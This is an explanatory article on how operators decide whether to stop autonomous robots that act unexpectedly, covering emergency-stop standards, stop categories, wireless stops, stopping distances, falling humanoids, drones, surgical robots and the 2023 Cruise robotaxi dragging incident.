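# Human override and emergency stops for autonomous robots that act in unfamiliar ways

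## What an operator decides when a robot does something unfamiliar

Autonomous robots move goods through warehouses, assemble parts, explore tunnels and drive passengers across cities without anyone steering them. In many of these jobs, a human operator is responsible for watching the robot, on site or remotely, and can stop or correct it. An override is any human command that replaces or blocks what the robot would have done, such as a stop or a new route sent while the robot keeps moving. Deciding whether to override is hard when the robot does something unfamiliar, meaning something the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The operator must then choose whether to stop the robot, correct it or let it continue, usually with little time and incomplete information.

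Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm has been told to carry a box to a loading bay. Halfway down the aisle it puts the box on the floor and backs away, which the operator has never seen it do. Its cameras may have detected a spill ahead, in which case leaving the box short of the wet patch is sensible. Or its controller may have failed, in which case its next movement is unpredictable. The operator, watching from the far end of the aisle, can't tell which has happened. If there is a spill, stopping the robot leaves it and the box in the aisle, delaying the delivery and perhaps holding up a forklift. If the controller has failed, letting the robot continue may send it backwards into a rack or a person.

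### Unfamiliar, wrong, failed, unsafe

A robot's action may be familiar to one person watching and unfamiliar to another. Familiar and unfamiliar actions can each be right or wrong for the situation on the warehouse floor, which gives four cases.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The robot takes the box along its usual route to the bay | The robot takes the wrong box along its usual route |
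| Unfamiliar | The robot puts the box down and backs away from a spill | The robot puts the box down and backs away from nothing |

A robot can carry the wrong box along its usual route, so that nothing about its movement looks unusual. An operator who steps in only when surprised will not catch this mistake.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating unfamiliar behaviour as an error. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, set up a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and studied 49 people who used it. The robot made 43 real errors, such as failing to pick up a coffee capsule. Some customers also counted three correct behaviours as errors. The arm gripped cups tightly because its designers wanted it to hold them reliably. It took two cups at a time so that a full one would not be too hot. It also pulled hard on the capsule dispenser.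 Customers who tried to help sometimes made mistakes without noticing and blamed the robot for the results.

What people find unfamiliar also changes with experience. In the same study, about 43% of the returning customers reacted visibly when the robot got something right that it had got wrong before, because the correct action now surprised them.

Researchers use the word "error" in two ways. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), which describes a research competition on detecting errors in conversations with robots, distinguishes between departures from the system's design and departures from what the user expects. The tight grip on the coffee cup is an error only in the second sense.

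A robot has "failed", which is narrower than being "wrong", when some part of its hardware or controller is not doing what its makers built it to do. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) gives three examples, staged on video with a robot that was supposed to put a water bottle in the trash. In a slip, the gripper fails to open and the arm pushes the bottle instead of picking it up. In a lapse, the arm moves towards the bottle, freezes, and eventually returns to rest. In a mistake, the robot throws away a reusable thermos. The lapse is the difficult case for an operator because a robot that has stopped a task for a good reason can look much the same.

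A robot can also make mistakes when all its parts are working. For example, it may put a box in the wrong place because glare on dry concrete closely resembles the spills in its training data. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives an example from automatic parking. A driver sees that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. She could take over, but Herrmann argues that she should also know whether a camera under the car is dirty or the system cannot deal with that kind of ground at all. A dirty camera casts doubt on the car's other movements until someone cleans it, whereas a system that only lacks a rule about tree roots may park well everywhere else.

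A robot can also be unsafe while doing exactly what people asked of it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 learned robot controllers through simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks and checked both whether they completed each task and how they did it. Fifteen controllers completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, yet between 18% and 28% of their runs broke at least one safety rule. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of the successful runs did. An operator who sees the box arrive at the bay has therefore learned rather little about whether the trip was safe. The rules are strict, however, and some concern spills and breakages more than injuries. Moving a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation, as does tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. There were also no people in the simulated rooms, so the figures do not show how often such runs would hurt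 someone.

### Three senses of "right"

So far, "right" has had more than one meaning. An action may be right because it serves the task, because it harms no one, or because the operator would have wanted it if they had known what was on the floor. The condition is needed because an operator who doesn't know about a spill just wants the box at the bay.

Putting the box down in the aisle could serve the task and still be unsafe or not what the operator wanted. If the robot sets the box down before reaching a spill, that serves the task, provided someone mops the floor and the robot then finishes the delivery. Whether it is safe depends on the aisle, because someone could trip over a box at shin height just past a corner. The operator might also have preferred the robot to stand still and hold the box, perhaps because forklifts use that aisle all day.

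*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published by the robotics company Generalist in August 2026, describes a robot whose developers had trained it briefly to put a block into a bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed the paper, put the block in, and sometimes laid the paper back on top. Its training for the task had not included a covered bowl. Another robot, trained to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, used a banana when there was no brush. Both actions served the task, but people may not have wanted the banana used that way, and they plainly would not want a sterile instrument used that way. Some of the robots trained to place a single block also began sorting blocks by colour, which nobody had asked for but which did no harm.

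Generalist wrote in its April 2026 announcement of an earlier model, GEN-1, that success in robotics is "ultimately user-defined", and that behaviour nobody trained for can be a strength but at times a liability. One of its examples is a robot reaching for a falling object. Most owners would welcome this because it serves the task, but not if a worker reaches for the same object.

No general rule determines which sense should take priority. In practice, preventing harm to people comes first. But an operator who stops a robot for sorting blocks is entitled to want it to do something else, and isn't making a mistake about safety.

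### Why learned controllers surprise people more often

An unfamiliar action by an older industrial robot almost certainly meant a malfunction. Engineers fixed the robot's path in advance and arranged the workplace around it, with parts arriving in the same spot every time. The robot could not put a box down for a good reason that wasn't in its program. It also coped badly with events its program didn't cover. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, said in 2025 that when industrial robots make unexpected contact, they "either emergency stop or smash through that contact", often without sensing that they have hit anything.

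A learned policy is a controller that developers train from data. They collect recordings of tasks, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its movements resemble those in the recordings or achieve the desired result. The finished policy turns camera images and other sensor readings, often together with an instruction in words, into movements. Policies that accept such instructions are called vision-language-action models. An engineer cannot inspect one of these models and find a written rule about wet floors. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes these models as usually opaque in their decisions and unpredictable in their behaviour.

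Robots are unpredictable partly because they can recombine what they learned from different training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which the company's developers asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. The robot got partway after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After a long search for where it had learned about air fryers, the developers found two recordings of a robot closing one and some material from a public dataset, all quite different from what the robot had done. An operator with only a few seconds to decide is therefore unlikely to work out why a robot is doing something unfamiliar.

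Robots may also act in unfamiliar ways when they recover from mishaps. When a washer slips out of position in the hand of a robot running GEN-1, the robot may set it down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to adjust its grip, or bring in its other hand. Generalist says these recoveries are well outside the training data. In the later model, Generalist found that improvisation was stronger when the robot had less training on the particular task. A robot set up in minutes for a new job may therefore surprise its operator more than one trained on that job for a long time, and the operator will also have had less time to learn how it behaves.

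A robot may also surprise its operator simply because its model is inconsistent. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that factories need a robot to behave the same way every time, but the output of vision-language-action models can vary from run to run and shift with small changes in the image or the wording of an instruction. The operator has to distinguish these variations, which have no good reason behind them, from unfamiliar behavior that is useful.

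None of this makes learned controllers less reliable overall. The Polish firm Nomagic says that putting a vision-language-action model into its customers' working warehouses roughly halved the interventions its robots caused (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks where its predecessor managed 64%. Neither figure measures the share of surprising actions that turned out to be right, which an operator would most need to calculate the odds. Surprising behavior from a scripted robot was strong evidence of a fault, but a learned policy may also do something surprising in response to a spill or a sheet of paper over a bowl.

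### Who may have to act

The on-site operator stands near the robot, can see the floor directly and can walk over to check for a spill. An emergency stop and the robot's arm may both be within reach. A single human action triggers the emergency stop, which overrides other commands and stays in effect until someone resets it.

A remote operator knows only what the robot sends and the network delivers. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated tunnel search in which the operator saw a map, the robot's planned path, camera feeds and a panel of status messages, with an emergency stop on the same screen. A wet patch outside the camera's view would not appear anywhere on that screen.

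Bystanders act even though they have no duty to watch the robot and often no training. The hallway customers whom Stiber and colleagues filmed physically helped the coffee robot in 44% of its errors. They had no stop button, but software paused the arm whenever it detected a hand in the robot's working space, so a customer could halt it without meaning to. Stopping a robot in an aisle creates an obstacle, whereas stopping a driverless vehicle also determines where its passenger is left, possibly on a railway crossing.

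### Needless halts and missed halts

An operator can make two kinds of mistake. A needless halt stops a robot whose action was correct, such as the warehouse robot retreating from a real spill. A missed halt lets a robot continue when its action is wrong, as when the operator watches the same robot retreat from nothing and assumes it must have a reason.

Needless intervention is common in experiments. The 27 participants in the tunnel study could each redirect the robot once per mission. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between the area the robot explored after their help and the area it explored alone. One experienced participant said after stepping in that the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a similar pattern among eight people supervising a simulated robot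 arm while it learned. They tended to intervene when progress stalled, and by the researchers' estimate of each action's value, their correction was better than the robot's own action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. The participants in both studies were correcting the robot, not stopping it, but both decisions rest on the same judgement that the robot is in trouble and needs help.

Missed halts are harder to count because nobody presses anything. The tunnel study includes something close to a missed halt. In one of its four missions, the robot kept moving without getting stuck, but late in the mission it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed. A stalled robot is easier to notice than one moving smoothly in the wrong direction.

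Herrmann connects the two errors to trust. People who trust a system less than its reliability warrants spend effort on unnecessary checks, and the whole operation performs worse, while people who trust it too much put equipment and lives at risk. An operator can avoid needless halts by never stopping the robot, or avoid missing many necessary ones by stopping it at every surprise, so a low count of either error alone does not show good judgement.

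Knowing that an action is wrong also does not settle whether to stop it. If the robot has put the box down for no reason and is now rolling slowly back to its charging station along an empty aisle, halting it achieves very little. If the operator cannot tell whether there is a spill and a colleague is walking up behind the robot, halting it is sensible even though the action may later prove correct. The drawbacks of a stop depend on the machine and on the category of stop, which determines whether and when the motors lose power. The operator therefore faces two separate questions, whether the action is right and whether to halt it. A third question, mainly for the people who design the robot and its controls, is which displays, explanations and automatic alarms help an operator answer the first two in time.

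## What an emergency stop does

An emergency stop is the most forceful override that most operators have. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 13850, sets out the rules for it. A single action, usually pressing a button, must trigger the stop in every mode of the machine. The stop overrides everything the machine is doing except other protective functions, such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire. It also latches, so no start command works until someone deliberately releases the button. Releasing the button must not set the machine moving; someone has to give a separate command for that.

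Suppose the operator presses the emergency stop button while the warehouse robot is backing away from the box. The robot stops and stays stopped, even if its controller is still sending commands to the wheels. If a colleague later finds the button pressed in and pulls it out, the robot won't start rolling backwards again.

ISO 13850 also requires designers to build the stop so that nobody has to consider its effects before pressing it. An operator who cannot tell whether there is a spill should not also have to work out whether the arm will drop its load. Designers should decide in advance how hard to brake, in what order to shut things down and what to leave switched on. A magnetic clamp, for example, may need to keep its power so that it doesn't release the part it is holding. Designers can plan for this fairly well with an arm bolted to the floor, because they know what surrounds it, but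 less well with a robot that may stop anywhere in a building. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* notes that humanoids and other balancing robots collapse when they lose power.

### Stop categories

An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers, while a stop category describes how the machine comes to rest. People often confuse the two, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

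| Stop category | Power to the motors | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Yes |
| 1 | On while the machine slows down, off once it has stopped | Yes |
| 2 | On while the machine slows down and afterwards | No |

Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes what the categories mean for one of the company's arms. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm slows down along the path and loses power once it has stopped. An arm reaching between two shelves might hit one in a category 0 stop but miss both in a category 1 stop. However, a category 1 stop requires the motors and their controls to work properly for a moment longer. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system develops a fault.

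JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, part of the motor maker's manual, explains that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on an assessment of the machine's risks. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motors powered, so the robot stays still only as long as its control system holds it still. An operator who pressed the button because the controller seemed to be failing would be relying on that same controller to keep the robot from moving.

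In the United States, the corresponding electrical standard, NFPA 79, once allowed only category 0 for emergency stops. A 2002 revision added category 1, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*.

### Protective stops, normal stops and pauses

A robot may also stop without anyone pressing an emergency stop. ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics*, 2025), the current ISO safety standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops.

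A protective stop is automatic. In an example from ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, a sensor detects a person and signals a dedicated safety input on the robot's controller. The robot may keep its motors powered afterwards, which makes it quicker to restart. For example, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists categories 0, 1 and 2 for a protective stop on the company's arms, but only 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

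A normal stop is for ordinary occasions such as the end of a shift. It should bring the robot to rest safely, for example without dropping what it is carrying. The 2025 edition newly requires robots to have one, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* says that this is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Workers with no other convenient way to stop a robot are likely to use the emergency stop for ordinary stops too.

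The standards also set different levels of reliability for the two stops, on a scale from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. The second part of the robot standard, ISO 10218-2, sets a default of level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop, according to IBF Solutions. The protective stop has the higher default because it has to work every time someone walks up to the robot, while the emergency stop is a backup. Manufacturers can exceed the defaults. Doosan rates its emergency stop at level e, with a calculated 2.87 dangerous failures per 100 million hours, or about one in 4,000 years of continuous operation. Its protective stop, at level d, has a calculated rate of about one in 640 years. These figures cover only equipment failures, not the chance that nobody presses the button.

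ISO 10218-1 does not fully cover many newer robots. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, so it would not cover a coffee robot in a university hallway. It also leaves out hazards from a mobile platform's movement, so it would cover the warehouse robot's arm but not the danger of the robot rolling into someone.

A software pause is a command to the program that moves the robot, and it works only if the program receives the command and carries it out. Operators usually find a pause convenient because the robot can resume where it left off, but it offers little protection when the program itself is the problem. Some on-screen buttons labelled "emergency stop" are really pauses, because they send a message through the same computer and software that run the robot.

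A robot looks much the same from a distance after any of these stops, so a person who sees the warehouse robot standing still cannot tell from that alone whether its motors have lost power or it is about to move again. *Industrial robots* (2015), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists "waiting positions and unexpected start-up" among the particular hazards of industrial robots.

### Finding and pressing the button

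An emergency stop control has to be easy to recognise and use under stress. It is red, on a yellow background where possible, and often has a mushroom-shaped head that a person can hit with their palm. *Collaborative Cyborg Backpack Platform (CoBorg) Standards Presentation*, a set of slides by five Carnegie Mellon University students (D'Ascoli, Lord-Fonda and colleagues), summarises the detailed rules of ISO 13850. Each operator station needs a stop within direct reach, between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above where the operator stands. The control can be a button, a rope or wire, a bar, a handle or a foot pedal, but the list does not include an icon on a screen.

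Students building a robotic backpack found its emergency push button awkward, so they replaced it with a red pull cord, like those on treadmills, which the wearer could identify and pull more easily.

Every location for a mobile robot's stop button has a drawback. A button on the robot is always near the hazard, but pressing it means approaching a machine that is behaving strangely. A button on the wall stays in a familiar place, but the robot may be at the other end of the building. A portable control can stay within the operator's reach, but only if they remember to carry it.

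People also press emergency stops by accident, perhaps by leaning on one or catching it with a trolley. ISO 13850 allows a protective shroud around the button to make this less likely. IDEC, a switch manufacturer, advises designers to consider first whether a better location would solve the problem, and notes that a shroud must have no sharp edges. A shroud may also obstruct someone who needs to press the button in a hurry.

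People can also be confused about which machines a button stops. The standard calls this the button's span of control. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* explains that it can be a section of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines. A red button on a warehouse wall might stop the conveyor beside it but not the robot passing in front of it. D'Ascoli and colleagues note that the button and its background should be free of text and symbols, so a sign showing what the button stops must go elsewhere.

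If one button stops every robot in the building, an operator doesn't have to work out which button to press, but may hesitate to halt forty robots because one has put down a box. A button that stops only some of the robots avoids this hesitation but can leave a nearby machine running. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, partly addresses this by requiring stops to cover hazards where one robot's work area meets another area.

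### From the button to the brake

Engineers usually wire an emergency stop so that current flows through it until someone presses the button, which breaks the circuit. A cut cable or loose plug also breaks the circuit, so these faults stop the robot instead of leaving it with a button that doesn't work. The button normally has two sets of contacts on separate circuits, so if one set sticks, the other can still trigger the stop.

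The two circuits lead to a safety relay or a safety-rated controller, a computer that runs a small, fixed program and continually checks itself for faults. The controller does not plan routes or interpret camera images. If only one circuit opens, the controller still stops the robot and normally blocks a restart until someone has repaired the fault. Some systems send the signal over a safety-rated data network instead of dedicated wires, a practice NFPA 79 has also allowed since 2002.

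The controller then acts on the drives, the electronics that supply current to the motors. A function called safe torque off prevents a drive from making its motor turn. This corresponds to a category 0 stop, according to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*. A category 1 stop uses a function called safe stop 1, in which the drive slows the motor and then switches to safe torque off. One version switches after a fixed time, even if the motor has not slowed down.

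The robot's computers and cameras can stay on during an emergency stop. Cutting off all electricity is a separate emergency function, mainly for electrical dangers such as a person touching a live part. German safety guidance calls stopping a machine *Not-Halt* and switching off its electricity *Not-Aus*, according to the accident insurer BG RCI (2024).

A robot arm can sag under its own weight when its motors lose torque, and Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, warns that vertical axes without brakes can drop after a shutdown. Robot arms therefore commonly have brakes that electric current holds open and springs close when the power goes off. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, says that electric robots are faster and safer to stop in an emergency than robots driven by compressed air or hydraulic fluid.

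None of these steps depends on the learned policy. The policy may keep sending movement commands, but the drives cannot carry them out. The stop therefore works even if the operator doesn't know why the robot put the box down or whether its policy is working. But if a developer implements the stop as a message to the computer that runs the policy, a crash or overload there could block the message.

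### Wireless stops

Mobile robots cannot trail a cable back to their operators, so a portable stop has to use radio or another wireless link. With a wired button, a broken cable cuts the current and stops the robot. But if a wireless control transmitted only when someone pressed the button, the robot could not distinguish a broken link from an unpressed button, because it would receive nothing in either case.

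Usually, the portable control repeatedly sends an "alive" signal, and the robot stops if it receives no valid signal for a set time. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 62745, 2017) describes the messages that such systems exchange. Each message can contain a command, an address so that the wrong robot doesn't respond, and a code for detecting transmission errors. A "neutral" message contains no command that would activate a hazardous movement, so the control can keep sending it while the operator does nothing. The standard distinguishes an automatic stop from an emergency stop.

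Designers must decide how long the robot waits before it treats the signal as lost. Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and waits half a second. If the link fails just as the operator presses the button, the robot travels another 0.75 metres before it starts to brake. With a wait of a tenth of a second, it would travel only 0.15 metres. But with a shorter wait, a brief loss of signal behind a steel rack can stop a robot that was working properly.

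Restarting after a wireless emergency stop also takes more care. Under the clause of ISO 13850 that D'Ascoli and colleagues quote, restoring power after an interruption must not cancel the stop. Someone first has to release the button on the portable control. If the operator cannot see everything that the button stops, there must also be a fixed reset control on or near the machinery, so that someone can check that the reason for the stop has gone. A person who stops a robot from another room may therefore need someone beside the robot to restart it.

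### How far the robot travels before it stops

Even a perfectly reliable stop takes time. The robot keeps moving while the operator notices the problem and presses the button, and while the signal reaches the brakes. It then needs some distance to slow down. For a robot moving in a straight line, the total distance is

d = v(t_human + t_system) + v²/(2a)

where v is the robot's speed, t_human is the time the operator takes to notice and press, t_system is the delay before braking begins, and a is the rate at which the robot slows down.

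In a hypothetical case, the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second. The operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and press the button, the system takes another 0.2 seconds to start braking, and the robot then slows at 2 metres per second squared. The robot travels 2.25 metres before the operator presses the button, another 0.3 metres before it begins to brake, and about 0.56 metres while braking. It travels about 3.1 metres in total, nearly three quarters of it before the operator presses the button.

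The next table changes one of these invented figures at a time.

| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 m |
| The brakes are twice as strong | 2.8 m |
| The robot moves at half the speed | 1.4 m |
| The operator hesitates for another second | 4.6 m |
| A sensor triggers the stop, with no human delay | 0.9 m |

Better brakes help little because the robot covers most of the stopping distance before braking starts. Lower speed helps much more because it shortens the distance travelled both before and during braking. Unfamiliar actions tend to make operators hesitate, and each extra second an operator spends wondering whether there is a spill lets the robot travel another 1.5 metres.

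The formula assumes that the robot brakes steadily on a level floor with good grip. A heavy load, a slope or the spill could make the stopping distance longer. ISO 10218-1 includes a mandatory annex on measuring a robot's stopping time and distance, but those measurements cannot include the time a particular operator takes to decide.

### Why the button cannot replace guarding

If a person were standing two metres behind the warehouse robot as it backed away from the box, the robot would hit them before an emergency stop could halt it, given the original figures. A sensor that detected the person at two metres and triggered a protective stop would halt the robot more than a metre away from them.

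ISO 13850 calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards such as fences, interlocked gates and sensors. Leuze explains that it ranks below safer design and technical safeguards because a person has to trigger it. It also does nothing to keep people away from the hazard. Microsoft therefore requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

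Pressing the emergency stop does not make it safe to climb in and repair the robot. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop does not count as a way to prevent an unexpected start, since someone else could release the button and restart the machine. Before reaching into the arm, a technician should disconnect its power and lock the switch in the off position.

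## When stopping is itself dangerous

A safe state is a condition in which a robot can remain without causing harm. The warehouse robot is in one once a technician has locked off its power. Robot arms and wheeled robots usually reach a safe state when their motors lose power and their brakes close, but other machines may not. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia gives two examples of putting equipment into a safe state: removing power from an electric motor and opening a valve to relieve pressure. Switching everything off would remove power from the motor but might leave the valve shut.

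The safe state also depends on the situation. The warehouse robot can safely stand in an empty aisle, but not across a fire exit during an evacuation. If its arm has pinned a worker's hand against a shelf, cutting the power engages the brakes and keeps the hand pinned.

### Humanoids fall over

A wheeled robot stays upright without power because its weight rests above the area between its wheels, called its support polygon. A standing humanoid's support polygon is much smaller, roughly the area covered by its feet and the gap between them. Its motors must keep making small corrections to hold its weight above that area, and it sometimes has to step to avoid falling.

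The usual way to make a robot arm bolted to the floor safe is to brake every joint and switch off the power, but a humanoid with locked joints can topple. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that a study group at the IEEE, an engineering association, advises designers to assume that any locked pose is unstable. The group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models and found an average height of 163 centimetres and weight of 66 kilograms.

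Suppose a robot of average height locks its joints while leaning five degrees and falls like a stiff, uniform rod. By a rough calculation, it hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). An operator who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press a button would be too late to affect the fall.

Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a 2025 trade show that the industry did not even have "that easy big red button e-stop capability", according to Tech Briefs (2025). Deciding what a balancing robot should do when someone presses such a button is much harder than fitting one.

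Carrying a load complicates a stop further, and Agility's robot, Digit, carries plastic crates called totes. If a robot like Digit drops a full tote, its balance suddenly changes and the tote may land on someone's foot. If it keeps hold, the weight pulls it forward as it bends its knees. In the gentlest stop, the robot would put the tote down, lower itself to the floor and then cut its power, but this takes time and a clear patch of floor. Wise listed payload control and safety responses among seven problems the industry must solve before humanoids can leave their enclosed work areas.

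### What a gentle stop depends on

The IEEE group suggests classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column below shows what each response needs to work, and is not part of the group's scheme.

| Level | What the robot does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every component immediately | The cut-off |
| 1 | Brakes to absorb the energy of its movement | The brakes |
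| 2 | Curls up to take less space, whatever is around it | Power, motors and joint control |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state | All of these, plus sensors and planning software |
| 3-1 | Does the same after losing its main power source | All of these, plus reserve power for the joints |
| 4 | Always operates so that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby | Sensors and planning before the failure |

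Gentler stops generally need power, time and working software, and an operator often presses the emergency stop because one of these is missing. A robot with a loose battery cable and no reserve power cannot kneel. If a robot's balance software has failed, it may not be able to lower itself safely. If its arm is about to hit someone, a controlled kneel may take too long.

A level 4 robot avoids this problem by preparing for a collapse, for example by choosing a pose from which it would fall away from the nearest person. This limits what it can do in ordinary work, and in a crowded aisle there may be no harmless direction to fall. Prather and Keller describe a simpler precaution, in which the robot plants both feet and stands almost motionless when someone comes close. The trigger distance could be about the robot's height, and longer in the direction it is moving.

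A gentle stop can also hurt someone. Most safety standards require that a stop create no new hazards, but a humanoid may have to swing an arm or step sideways to avoid falling. In doing so, it could hit a person who would have been safe if the robot had fallen away from them.

Engineers also cannot yet say how reliable such a stop is. Doosan can calculate a failure rate for its robot arms' emergency stop because it knows how often the components break. Prather and Keller explain that this method doesn't work for balance. Whether a robot stays upright depends on its posture, the floor and whatever has just bumped into it, so it can fall even when every part is working. They suggest measuring how often the robot stays upright instead, but they found no standard tests for this.

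### A standard for balancing robots

Nearly all robot safety standards assume that the robot's base is fixed or stays upright without power. The IEEE group found one exception, the US standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, which does not exclude legged robots. However, it covers tipping only from loads that are too heavy or too far from the base. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, refers designers to tests for wheelchairs.

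ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they move on legs or wheels. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, which the committee was reviewing and could change. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a European version began in January 2026.

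The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It covers the robot itself, and a planned second part will cover fitting the robot into a particular workplace. 周 and 张 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that China is also planning compulsory standards for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids, and that its industry ministry asked for public comments on the plans in December 2026.

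Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer dealt with standards.

### Drones and surgical robots

ISO's draft also excludes flying and surgical robots, which have different problems when they stop.

A drone held up by rotors falls when its motors lose power. From 50 metres, ignoring air resistance, it hits the ground in about 3.2 seconds at about 113 kilometres per hour. Hovering is safer, but only while the battery lasts and the drone can measure its position. Flying back to its starting point takes more energy than landing immediately and needs a clear route, but there may be a lake or a motorway directly below. A stop command can make the drone hover at first, but should normally end in a landing. Cutting the motors makes sense mainly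 when the drone is over empty ground and no longer responds to commands, especially if it is heading for a crowd.

A surgical robot may be gripping tissue when it stops. The instrument can tear the tissue if the arm sags, and even if the brakes hold the arm still, the patient's breathing may move the tissue against the instrument. Opening the grip can also be dangerous, because the instrument may be holding a bleeding vessel closed. The robot should usually keep its position and its grip while the surgeon decides what to do. The staff also need a way to open the grip by hand if the power fails.

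### Vehicles and the minimal risk condition

A driverless vehicle can stand without power, but other traffic may hit it or be unable to get past. When the vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, a widely used set of definitions for automated driving. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible, and that safety is explicitly outside J3016's scope.

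A vehicle can reach this condition by stopping in its lane or by pulling over. Stopping in the lane is quicker and requires less from the vehicle, but it can block a fire engine or leave a passenger in moving traffic. Many vehicles may also stop at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco. Pulling over clears the lane, but the vehicle has to keep driving while something is wrong.

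In a filing to a California regulator, Cruise (2024), then General Motors' driverless taxi company, described five levels of response to faults. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift. With a more serious one, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. If the fault put its driving ability at risk, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, a backup slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its lane. The cars with the most serious faults were therefore likely to stop in the most dangerous places, because they were the least able to drive elsewhere.

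### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the street ahead against the pedestrian signal. The Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres per hour and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting her, with her underneath.

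The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the car's software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision. Just before the impact, the car's body hid all of the woman except her raised leg from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the software treated a side collision as less serious and commanded the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the place where it had stopped as acceptable.

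The car eventually stopped because her body resisted its movement, so one wheel spun and the wheel sensors' readings no longer matched. The software treated this mismatch as a fault and began to stop the car 5.8 seconds after the impact. It came to rest three seconds later. Without that fault response, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her as far as 30 metres. A side camera had shown her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

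Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. A monitor that checked only for such faults would therefore not have stopped the car from pulling over. Exponent also concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. Koopman disagrees, arguing from the same investigation that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

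Exponent and Koopman agree more closely on what should have happened next. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote assistance, in which a human advises a driverless vehicle from a distance. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

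Cruise had reason to get its cars out of the way quickly, because the public and city officials had criticised it for blocking traffic and emergency crews. But blocking a lane for a few more seconds would have done little harm compared with driving over someone. When a vehicle may have hit a person, it should need much stronger evidence to move than to stay still.

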